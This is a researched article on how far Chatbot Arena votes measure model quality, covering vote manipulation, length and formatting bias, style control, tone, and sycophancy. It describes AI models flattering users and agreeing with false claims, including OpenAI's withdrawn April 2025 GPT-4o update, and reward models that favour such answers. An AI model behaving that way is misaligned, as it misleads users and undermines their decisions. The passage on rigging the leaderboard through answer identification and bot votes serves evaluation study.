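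### Careless and hostile votes

Some visitors may vote without reading the answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated this by replacing 10% of the votes in an older public release of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they examined, one rose from 39th place to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed in 21st.

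Random votes don't favour any particular model, which is why one model rose and another fell. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so their positions depended on few votes, and models in the middle of a table often have similar scores. Random votes also shrink the gaps between models slightly. A model that would win 60% of its battles with careful voting will win 59% if a tenth of the votes are random. This much carelessness therefore matters mainly when models are close together or have few votes. Nobody has measured what share of Arena's votes are careless, but the battles over greetings suggest that some people pick a winner regardless of the answers.

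Hostile votes do more damage because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues used 10% of the votes to promote a chosen model, each of the three models they tried rose at least four places. An attacker has to recognise the model's answers, which are labelled only "Model A" or "Model B", and a developer can do this by checking the probability its own model assigns to each word. The researchers' version of this test identified more than 90% of the target's answers. In October 2024 they also got an automated script past the site's bot checks and submitted 100 queries with votes, choosing "tie" every time to avoid disturbing the ranking.

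*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that it would take roughly a thousand votes to alter a simulated copy of the ranking that has no defenses. Arena has since added the filter against arbitrary voting patterns, so neither simulation exactly matches the current site.

### Evidence that votes track capability

Voters seem to respond to more than manner, because better access to facts helps a model on some questions. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, in Arena's ordinary text section. They hid the citations so that voters couldn't be impressed by them. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well, with 143 wins for the one with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. On simple factual questions, however, voters significantly preferred the version with search.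 In the search section, where visitors ask more about current events, the version without search lost to other models by 126 votes to 90.

Votes also broadly agree with benchmark results. In the maths battles that Jung and colleagues studied, correctness and voters' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. MiniMax-M1 placed 19th overall but first in the maths votes, and it was fourth for accuracy. This suggests that maths voters were not judging only by how pleasing the answers were.

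Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied a wider range of prompts, using English-language battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Models with higher benchmark scores won more votes, even after he controlled for the style of their answers. He estimates that a model scoring ten points higher on a 100-point index of seven benchmarks would win about 58% of decisive votes against an otherwise identical rival. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 models also did better than the smaller ones. Benchmarks have flaws, including leaked questions, but their scores don't depend on what visitors find pleasant to read.

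### How much of the improvement is intelligence?

Caoui went on to estimate how much of what users gained from newer models came from greater intelligence. His method treats a vote as economists treat a purchase, as evidence of how much someone values each feature of a product. The value of an answer to a user is

value = style of the answer + capability of the model + unexplained quality + chance

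where the user's tastes determine how much each feature counts. The voter picks the answer with the higher value, or "both are bad" if neither reaches a minimum.

Caoui first measures the style of every answer, including its length, formatting, readability and tone. He then estimates how votes depend on style and on a separate quality number for each model, which captures whatever makes the model's answers win beyond their measured style. He allows tastes to differ between users and between prompts, since a table may help in a comparison of phones and hurt in a poem. Finally, he compares the quality numbers with three stand-ins for intelligence: the models' benchmark scores, the amount of text they can handle at once, and whether they reason before answering.

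After estimating users' tastes, he calculated how satisfied a user would be with the models available in July 2024 and in July 2025. He did the same for an imaginary case in which the 2025 models kept their capabilities but wrote in the average style of 2024. The satisfaction units in the table have no everyday meaning.

| Prompts | July 2024 | 2025 models in 2024 style | July 2025 | Share of gain credited to intelligence |
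|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.60 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 61% |
| Coding | 4.20 | 5.24 | 5.66 | 71% |
| Practical guidance | 4.81 | 5.87 | 6.69 | 56% |

Across all prompts, satisfaction rose by 1.75 units. With style held as it was in 2024, it rose by 1.06 units, or 61% of the full increase. The table's figures apply if people choose the best model for each prompt. If they use only one company's models, the share is 58% overall and 68% for coding.

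The 61% is a share of one year's gain in satisfaction, so it doesn't mean that 61% of votes go to the more capable model. It also depends on several assumptions.

Caoui infers whether an answer was correct from the benchmark scores of the model that wrote it, rather than measuring correctness directly. If high-scoring models also write answers that are pleasing in ways the style measures miss, his method will attribute some of that appeal to intelligence. Counting length as style could bias the result the other way because, as Caoui acknowledges, a longer answer may be more complete or accurate. He also warns that Arena's technical voters may notice differences that most people would not, although he adjusts the mix of prompts to match what people ask ChatGPT.

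A larger problem is that the intelligence share includes the benefit of having more models to choose from. Caoui's list of available models grew from 11 to 22. In this type of calculation, doubling the options raises satisfaction by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69 units, even if the new models are on average no better than the old ones. That is about two-thirds of the 1.06 units credited to intelligence. Without it, better models account for 0.37 units and better style for 0.69. The votes still show that people value capability, but the 61% probably overstates capability's share of the year's gain.

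### When a voter can tell

Voters are most likely to spot the right answer when the task is short, the subject is familiar and they can check the answer. A visitor who asks a model to sort a list of customers by city can quickly see whether half the names are missing. In the votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, data processing was the subject whose ranking differed most from the overall ranking. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. The researchers had a language model suggest why voters preferred those answers, and it cited correctness and precision. This is not strong evidence of voters' motives, but it is a plausible explanation for a task where mistakes are easy to see.

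People don't always check answers even when they can, as the wrong votes on discounts and taxes show. Checking also takes time. The Berkeley students needed several minutes per battle even though most answers were short, and a visitor who is only trying out the site has little reason to spend that long. A quick trial of code can also be misleading. A program that sorts three names correctly may fail on a list of 10,000 or on a name with an accent, and the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment often approved faulty programs that they were free to run.

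Long answers on unfamiliar subjects are the hardest for voters to judge. Someone who asks for a summary of a 60-page contract usually wants to avoid reading it, so they are unlikely to notice that the summary leaves out a penalty clause. Votes may therefore be least informative about correctness on the questions where people most need a correct answer.

Other questions have no correct answer. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, yet their agreement on qualities such as reasoning and organisation ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of only 0.27. The researchers thought such votes could still be informative, since an even split can show that two models are about equally good at a task.

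## How far do length and formatting move votes?

In August 2024, Arena ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best. That didn't match the experience of some people who used both, and LMSYS wondered whether voters were responding to how the answers looked. It introduced a method called style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression to estimate each model's score as if the two answers in every battle had the same style.

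### How style control works

The method starts with four counts for each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. (Chatbots produce the last three in Markdown, a simple markup that chat sites display as headings, bold type and bullet points.) For each count, LMSYS takes the relative difference between the two answers:

(A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The result always lies between −1 and 1.

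LMSYS then puts the four differences on a common scale. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, applied the method to votes of their own and describe this step as standardising, which means dividing each difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it usually varies. Each battle's row in the regression gains four columns for these numbers, and the prediction becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

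where a and b are the models' strengths, σ is the logistic formula, each z is one of the standardised differences, and each γ is the style coefficient that goes with it. The regression finds the strengths and the four coefficients together, by minimising the same penalty as before.

The regression estimates the length coefficient from how each model's answer length varies from prompt to prompt. If one model always wrote exactly twice as much as its rivals, the votes could not separate the effect of its length from its strength. The coefficient rises if models win more often when they write more than usual. The regression then applies the coefficient to the lasting differences between models, so a model that usually writes more than its opponents loses points and a terse one gains them.

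If Model A's answer in the jacket battle has 30 tokens and Model B's has 120, the relative difference in length is 90/150, or 0.6 in B's favour. B has two bold headings and A has none, which gives a relative difference of 1, the largest possible. The formatting measures are crude, because B would get the same figure with one bold word or with forty.

### What the coefficients amount to

LMSYS's first fit and a refit eight months later gave similar results. The later figures come from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, which fitted length and formatting alongside measures of emoji and tone. The points columns show how many Elo points one extra standard deviation of each feature is worth.

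| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Points | Coefficient, April 2025 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 0.238 | 41 |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.020 | 3 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.029 | 5 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 3 | 0.014 | 2 |

Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer should get about 56% of the votes. How much longer that is depends on how widely lengths vary on Arena. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an assumed figure, the answer would be nearly twice as long as its rival. Model B's answer about the jacket would then be two standard deviations longer than Model A's and should get about 62% of the votes. An advantage of one standard deviation is equivalent to 43 points, more than the 24 that separated the first and seventh models in the text ranking of November 2026.

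The figures for formatting are low partly because the regression also includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so length and formatting partly account for the same wins. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold passages from 0.019 to 0.056. When it left out formatting instead, the length coefficient rose only from 0.249 to 0.267. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant feature and that formatting had a much smaller effect.

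Style control changed some models' ranks substantially. Several models in the table below share a rank because Arena at the time gave equal ranks to models it could not separate statistically.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
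| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone, even though length has by far the larger coefficient. Presumably its answers were much less formatted than its rivals' but not much shorter. On the prompts that Arena classes as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. A modest change in score can move a model several places when others have similar scores, but the fall gives some support to users who had doubted GPT-4o-mini's position.

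### From optional extra to default

Newer models have long since overtaken those, but style control has become part of the main ranking. At first it was optional. The reason given in a 2024 interview with Angelopoulos and his colleague Wei-Lin Chiang, Latent Space's *In the Arena*, was that making it the default would put the platform's own opinion about style into the ranking. According to Huang, Wang and colleagues, it has been the default since May 2025, so the text scores that people usually quote already adjust for the four features.

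In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in its search section. It made an exception for that section, returning its ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit while it studied the difference.

The April 2025 coefficients are probably still a fair guide to the months that followed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of about 140,000 battles from April to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. But Caoui found that the average answer in that period was twice as long as in the summer of 2024, with 18 bold passages instead of 6 and more than 14 bullet points instead of 5. When all models lengthen their answers together, the relative differences between them stay the same, so their scores can stay the same too.

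Companies' models differ enough in style for style control to matter. In Caoui's data, xAI and Google models wrote the longest answers, OpenAI's came next, and Anthropic's were consistently shorter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in 30–40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Tables are not among the four features in Arena's style control, so it corrects for them only to the extent that they correlate with length or the formatting it does measure.

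### Long answers on other platforms

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons shown to people during their ordinary conversations on the company's chat app. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale AI controlled for length, Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. When it controlled for formatting, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. Scale AI accessed o3 through an interface that often returned plain text, so the model probably lost votes because of its formatting rather than its reasoning.

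RSI Arena produced more recent evidence in October 2026. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, and NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own chatbot built on that base, served as a reference. Visitors at a conference and online compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

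Across the ten models, median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rating. Progress on 12 capability benchmarks had a similar correlation with rating, at 0.73. The model that scored best on a hard mathematics competition ranked eighth in the voters' ratings.

Huang, Wang and colleagues then applied style control, with coefficients estimated from their own votes, which narrowed the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the ten models from 365 points to 208. The lowest-rated model, whose median answer was 61 tokens, gained 91 points but stayed last, and the highest-rated one lost 66. Length still had a correlation of 0.72 with the corrected ratings. With so few models, chance could easily produce a correlation as high as 0.65, so both figures are rough.

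Style control removed 43% of the spread while leaving much of the models' order intact. A rank correlation reflects only that order, so the 0.72 doesn't show that style control failed. Some of what remained after style control may have been deserved, because an agent that trained its model well may also have taught it to give fuller answers. Some of the short answers were plainly inadequate. More than a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers had fewer than 150 characters, and another model sometimes used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning, so the site had to prompt it again for a final answer.

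In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and retrained it, and visitors voted again. The table shows the style coefficients from both rounds, converted to rounded Elo points per standard deviation, beside Arena's.

| Feature | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round | Arena, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 | 68 | 43 |
| List items | 51 | 39 | 5 |
| Headers | −1 | 20 | 4 |
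| Bold passages | 39 | −1 | 3 |
| All four together | 118 | 126 | 56 |

The total effect of style hardly changed between the rounds, but the effects of individual features did. Bold type added 39 points in the first round and nothing in the second, while the effect of length more than doubled. The regression can estimate the total effect much better than each feature's effect, because each round had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes and the four features tend to rise and fall together. In the first round, the 95% interval for length alone ran from −6 to 64 points.

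Style seems to have counted for about twice as much in RSI Arena as on Arena. The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation is probably a bigger difference in style among RSI Arena's ten models, some of which answered in a sentence or two, than among the polished commercial models on Arena.

### Predicting winners without reading the answers

Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of LMArena battles from 11 style features covering word count, formatting, reading difficulty and tone. The analysis used about 98,000 battles with valid results from the 140,000 that LMArena had released. The regression ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor by far. Extra bullet points slightly reduced an answer's chances of winning after controlling for the other features, although Arena's coefficient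 for lists is positive. The two regressions include different features, which is enough to flip the sign of a small effect.

The 11 features explained only about 4% of the variation in results, by a standard measure of fit. Liu takes the remaining 96% as a sign that quality matters. It surely does, but that 96% also includes the effects of personal taste, careless voting and luck, so it doesn't measure how much quality matters.

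Liu also looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. If long answers win only because good models write them, style should not predict the winner when the models are about equally good. But the style features still ranked the winner higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% when using only the identities of the two models. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphing and bullet points became more important.

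These figures can't support Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". Liu chose pairs with nearly equal win rates, so the models' identities could hardly have predicted the winner, whatever voters cared about. The 58.5% figure is also not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The fall in the word-count coefficient is harder to interpret. It may mean that much of the advantage of long answers in the full data comes from strong models writing them. But win rates already include the effect of style. If two models win equally often and one writes longer answers, that model is probably weaker in some other way, which would make length seem less appealing to voters than it is.

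### When length comes with quality

Scale AI, Liu and Arena's researchers all analysed existing battles. None changed an answer's length to see whether the vote would change, so their coefficients show which features correlate with winning but not whether those features cause it.

Style control treats all length alike, though answers can be long for different reasons. Sometimes the extra words make the answer better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the steps writes more and may also give a better answer. Length can also accompany quality without causing it, since a model that knows a subject well has more to say. And it can accompany poor work, as when a model that doesn't know the answer rambles.

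An invented example shows how style control can remove too much or too little of a model's lead. Model X's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than model Y's, and X leads by 60 points before correction. The regression estimates that one standard deviation of length is worth 43 points, so style control cuts X's lead to 17. The table shows what the lead should be if the correction is meant to remove only the appeal of length itself.

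| What the 43 points consist of | Correct lead for X | Lead after style control | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 for bulk | 17 | 17 | None |
| 13 for bulk and 30 for worked reasoning | 47 | 17 | Removes 30 points too many |
| 63 for bulk, less 20 because models ramble when stuck | −3 | 17 | Removes 20 points too few |

If most of the 43 points reflect worked reasoning, style control lowers X's score for showing useful reasoning. If models tend to ramble when they are stuck, many of the long answers in the data are bad, and their low quality hides part of voters' preference for length. In that case, X gains the full 63 points from length, because it writes long answers even when it isn't stuck, and it should be 3 points behind after correction. The estimated coefficient and the corrected lead are the same in all three cases, so you can't detect the error from the regression results.

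Scale AI may have overcorrected in one of its analyses. Slower answers won more often on its platform, even after controlling for length and formatting. Scale AI suggested that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledged that something it hadn't measured might be responsible. For example, slow models may spend the time reasoning and sometimes reach better answers. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts, though not much on easy ones. When it controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. If thinking had improved the model's answers, this correction removed credit it deserved.

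Caoui found roughly the opposite on Arena, where voters liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores. He attributes this to the reasoning models' slowness, but his data did not include response times, so that explanation is also a guess. The two results show how easily a regression on votes can suggest a preference that voters may not have.

### Changing only the style

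A site could test the effect of formatting by showing the same answer with headings and bold type to a random half of its visitors and as plain paragraphs to the rest. Any consistent difference in the votes would come from the layout. Length is harder to test because the words added to make an answer longer may also make it more useful. In August 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. The April 2025 study by Chen and colleagues still relied on observational data.

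Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors comes fairly close to isolating the effect of length, because it included correct answers of about 50 and 100 words. The crowd clearly preferred the longer ones, and the more careful readers did too, by a similar margin. The careful readers may have thought 50 words was too short for the question, in which case their preference was reasonable. A preference for 100 words over 50 also doesn't imply a preference for 1,000 over 500.

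RSI Arena's second round offers a looser comparison because the agents made several changes to their models. The model that had come last raised its median answer from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled deficit against NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35. If only length had changed and style control worked perfectly, the deficit would have stayed the same. Either the retraining also improved the content of the model's answers, or style control left much of the appeal of longer answers uncorrected.

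Other models in that round show that length was not decisive. One gained 98 points against NVIDIA Instruct while its median answer stayed at about 320 tokens. The highest-rated model from the first round stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct even though its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

### Is clear layout part of a good answer?

Style control assumes that length and formatting are separate from an answer's quality, which is debatable. A recipe, for example, is easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph. If voters prefer a layout because it helps them, removing the layout's effect from the score makes it a worse measure of usefulness.

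Voters' preferences partly support this argument. Caoui found that bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, where readers are probably looking for one fact or following a series of steps. If formatting only made answers look impressive, it would probably help about equally for every kind of request. Voters also favoured complex language in mathematics and coding but mostly disliked it in practical guidance.

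The same finding shows a weakness in the overall ranking, which applies one coefficient for lists to every kind of prompt. For the same relative difference in list use, a model that uses lists only for instructions gets the same correction as one that puts them in condolence letters.

But usefulness can't explain every vote for a longer answer, because the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study preferred long, badly wrong answers to short, correct ones. On Arena, nobody has measured how often voters prefer a layout because it helps them and how often because it looks thorough.

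In the Latent Space interview, Arena's leaders agreed that voters have biases but said it was unclear whether these were good or bad. They explained that some people want to know which model would win if the answers were equally long, while others don't care. By their own reasoning, making style control the default favored the first group, but the choice is easy to defend because so many people read the ranking as a measure of capability.

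The best reason for discounting style is that it is easy to change. A firm that dislikes a model's long answers can often shorten them by adding a sentence to its standing instructions. Caoui notes that such instructions can alter a model's verbosity but have less influence on its deeper attributes. They can't, for example, give a model knowledge of tax law that it lacks. If two models differ only in how they lay out their answers by default, a firm that writes its own instructions has little reason to pay more for the one that voters prefer.

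Layout matters even less when no person reads the answer. Liu points out that models increasingly do work for other models, and a program that takes the totals from a sales report gains nothing from bold headings. But someone who uses a chatbot without special instructions gets its default layout with every answer. The score without style control may better predict which model that person would enjoy using, while the firm should look at the style-controlled score.

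## Do voters reward flattery, warmth and confidence?

Developers can change a model's tone or formatting without making it more capable. In April 2025 Arena's researchers noticed that recent models wrote more emotionally than earlier ones, and tested whether this won votes. Their method, sentiment control, adds emoji and emotional tone to the regression that already corrects for length and formatting.

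### How Arena measured tone

Chen and colleagues counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash give the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels: very positive (extremely enthusiastic and cheerful), positive (friendly and supportive), neutral (calm and factual), negative (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) or very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). The table shows the coefficients from two versions of the regression, with rounded Elo equivalents.

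| Feature | With length and formatting | Points | Tone and emoji only | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 5 | 0.042 | 7 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 3 | 0.026 | 5 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −4 | −0.046 | −8 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −7 | −0.052 | −9 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | −1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −1 | −0.005 | −1 |

Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, while emoji made almost no difference. In the fuller regression, the gap between neutral and very positive answers is about 9 points, enough to raise an answer's expected share of the vote from 50% to 51.4%. If the researchers standardised the tone labels as they did length, the effect of switching labels is somewhat larger.

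The effect looks much larger in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of about 98 points. In the regression, tone accounts for only a small part of that lead. The rest presumably comes from other things these answers had in common, such as being longer or coming from stronger models.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of the visitors in these comparisons had asked for rudeness, with prompts such as "Roast me".

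When the researchers controlled for style, tone and emoji together, Grok 3 and an experimental, chatty variant of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly, rose. The researchers warned that a positive tone may accompany better answers. An answer that fails to do what the visitor asked is likely to sound less positive, so part of the penalty for a neutral or negative tone may be a penalty for failing.

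### Why a friendly tone is not sycophancy

Sentiment control can't detect sycophancy because the researchers told Gemini to ignore the user's messages. That is a sensible way to isolate tone, but nobody can tell whether an answer agrees with a user's mistake without reading what the user said.

If the visitor with the jacket question suggests $96, the reply "So close! It's actually $100" is cheerful and correct, while "Yes, $96" is neutral in tone and sycophantic. Sentiment control would lower the rating of the model that gave the first reply relative to the model that gave the second.

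One of Chen and colleagues' sample answers has the same problem. A user asked when Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot replied that it never had and called the question nonsense. Gemini labelled this correct answer "very negative". A more agreeable model might have made up a date.

### Agreement in Arena's votes

To find sycophancy in votes, researchers have to compare each answer with what the user claimed. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues did this in *Feedback Forensics* (2025) for 10,000 English-language Arena battles from summer 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which answer showed more of a given trait, then checked how well its choices matched the votes. The table converts their agreement statistic into the approximate share of voters who picked the answer with more of the trait.

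| Trait | Battles where the answers differed | Votes for the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 30% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user | 11% | 66% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 5% | 65% |
| Makes confident statements | 43% | 62% |
| Compliments the question | 17% | 57% |
| Friendly tone | 36% | 53% |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | 27% | 41% |

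Voters favoured agreement with a mistake almost as strongly as they favoured correctness, but the two answers differed in sycophancy in only 5% of battles. A model that gave the more sycophantic answer in all of those battles would gain less than one percentage point of the vote, or about 5 Elo points. The same calculation for confidence gives about 34 Elo points, because answers differed in confidence much more often, while friendliness barely affected the vote.

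These figures are correlations, and the traits overlap, so a confident answer may also be a better one. The figures for correctness also depend on how well Gemini recognised factual errors. Raters do not always favour agreement. In MultiPref, a separate set of comparisons by paid raters, the answer that agreed with a mistake won about 32% of the time, although such cases made up only 2% of the data.

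In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta argue that agreement is a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction. They examined 12,759 cases from Arena in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and graded each answer's agreeableness from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a test on other examples, this grader matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time.

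In 52% of the Arena cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The winner was more agreeable in 28% and less agreeable in 20%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points before rounding. So when the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time.

Some of that preference is reasonable, because a model should agree with users who are right. The gap was 14 points when users made valid factual claims. But it was 23 points when they made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, where a user might want to hear that a quarrel was entirely someone else's fault. The gap was also wider when the stakes for the user were high (16 points) than when they were low (8 points).

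Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human voters have a weak preference for validation, mostly where agreement is appropriate. The 23-point gap doesn't fit that conclusion well, though it may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 cases and this one could be little larger than that. For the same kind of claim, the gap was slightly negative in Community Alignment, a data set designed to capture diverse values across five countries. The researchers suggest that Arena visitors may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values.

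### Confidence and hedging

Experiments suggest that a confident manner can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark errors in the answers. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that people dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In the human preference data studied, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones, but they also chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatically certain ones. The 41% figure for uncertainty in Findeis and colleagues' data fits this pattern.

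Voters are often sensible to mark down a hedge, because it may mean that the model lacks the answer and the other model has it. But when neither has the answer to a question, such as whether a landlord can keep a deposit, a response that expresses uncertainty will tend to lose to a guess, and the voter may have no way to tell that it was a guess.

Automated judges seem to favor sycophantic answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges preferred such answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of Arena answers selected for conflicts involving style. On average, the reward models scored the benchmark's preferred answer higher in only 33% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Developers often use such automated scores to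 train models, so a model can become more sycophantic than human voters would have made it.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Votes on existing answers can't isolate the effect of agreement, so several groups have built chatbots that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like an arena, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, for three exchanges each, and to choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three ran on the same model with the same instructions about tone and formatting.

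People chose the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Because the chatbots had identical instructions on tone, this is better evidence about agreement than a regression on tone. But it concerns personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to prefer.

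In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both accuracy and approval. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without persona instructions and with instructions for three personas: an "objective" one that held its position unless the user offered new evidence, a mild sycophant and an extreme sycophant. On factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with 81.9% correct, the model without instructions with 59.6%, the mild sycophant with 44.7% and the extreme sycophant with 8.7%. All four scored about the same on neutral questions, so the instructions had not changed the model's factual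 knowledge.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the ordinary model 4.41 and 4.26. They rated the extreme sycophant about as highly as the ordinary model, even though it had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure.

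The participants never saw the factual questions, and the topics they discussed had no agreed answers, so this result does not mean people knowingly preferred falsehoods. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the personas' manner as well as how much they agreed, so the objective persona may have lost approval because of how it disagreed.

People don't seem to want ever more agreement, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions, such as about investments and charitable giving, with or without a chatbot's advice. The standard chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Participants rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales, and slightly fewer wanted to use it again.

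These results are compatible if approval levels off, so that people like a chatbot less when it agrees much less than they are used to, but agreeing more than usual raises approval little and may lower it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their tasks to 102 other models, and all of them favoured the user's leaning, with no significant trend since 2024. When all the competitors on an arena are agreeable, extra flattery may help a model less than the experiments with neutral or challenging chatbots suggest.

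### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a company can release an overly agreeable model after its users have responded well to it. OpenAI began rolling out the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

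OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

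OpenAI's tests before release looked good. It had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials, the company looks at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

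By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from the model's use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that sycophantic conversations could cause distress. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

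All of these ratings and tests came from OpenAI's own users, not Arena voters, and neither account mentions Arena. They are still relevant to arenas because OpenAI's trials included side-by-side preferences, which resemble Arena battles, and the results did not reveal a fault so serious that OpenAI withdrew the model within days.

The case doesn't show that Arena's voters would have ranked the update highly, because ChatGPT's users often bring personal problems to a model they know, while an Arena visitor usually asks two anonymous models one question. It also doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. And it is weak evidence that people tire of flattery. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so the wider release may have exposed the problem simply because many more people used the model, even if nobody who had liked it changed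 their mind.

### Immediate and later judgements

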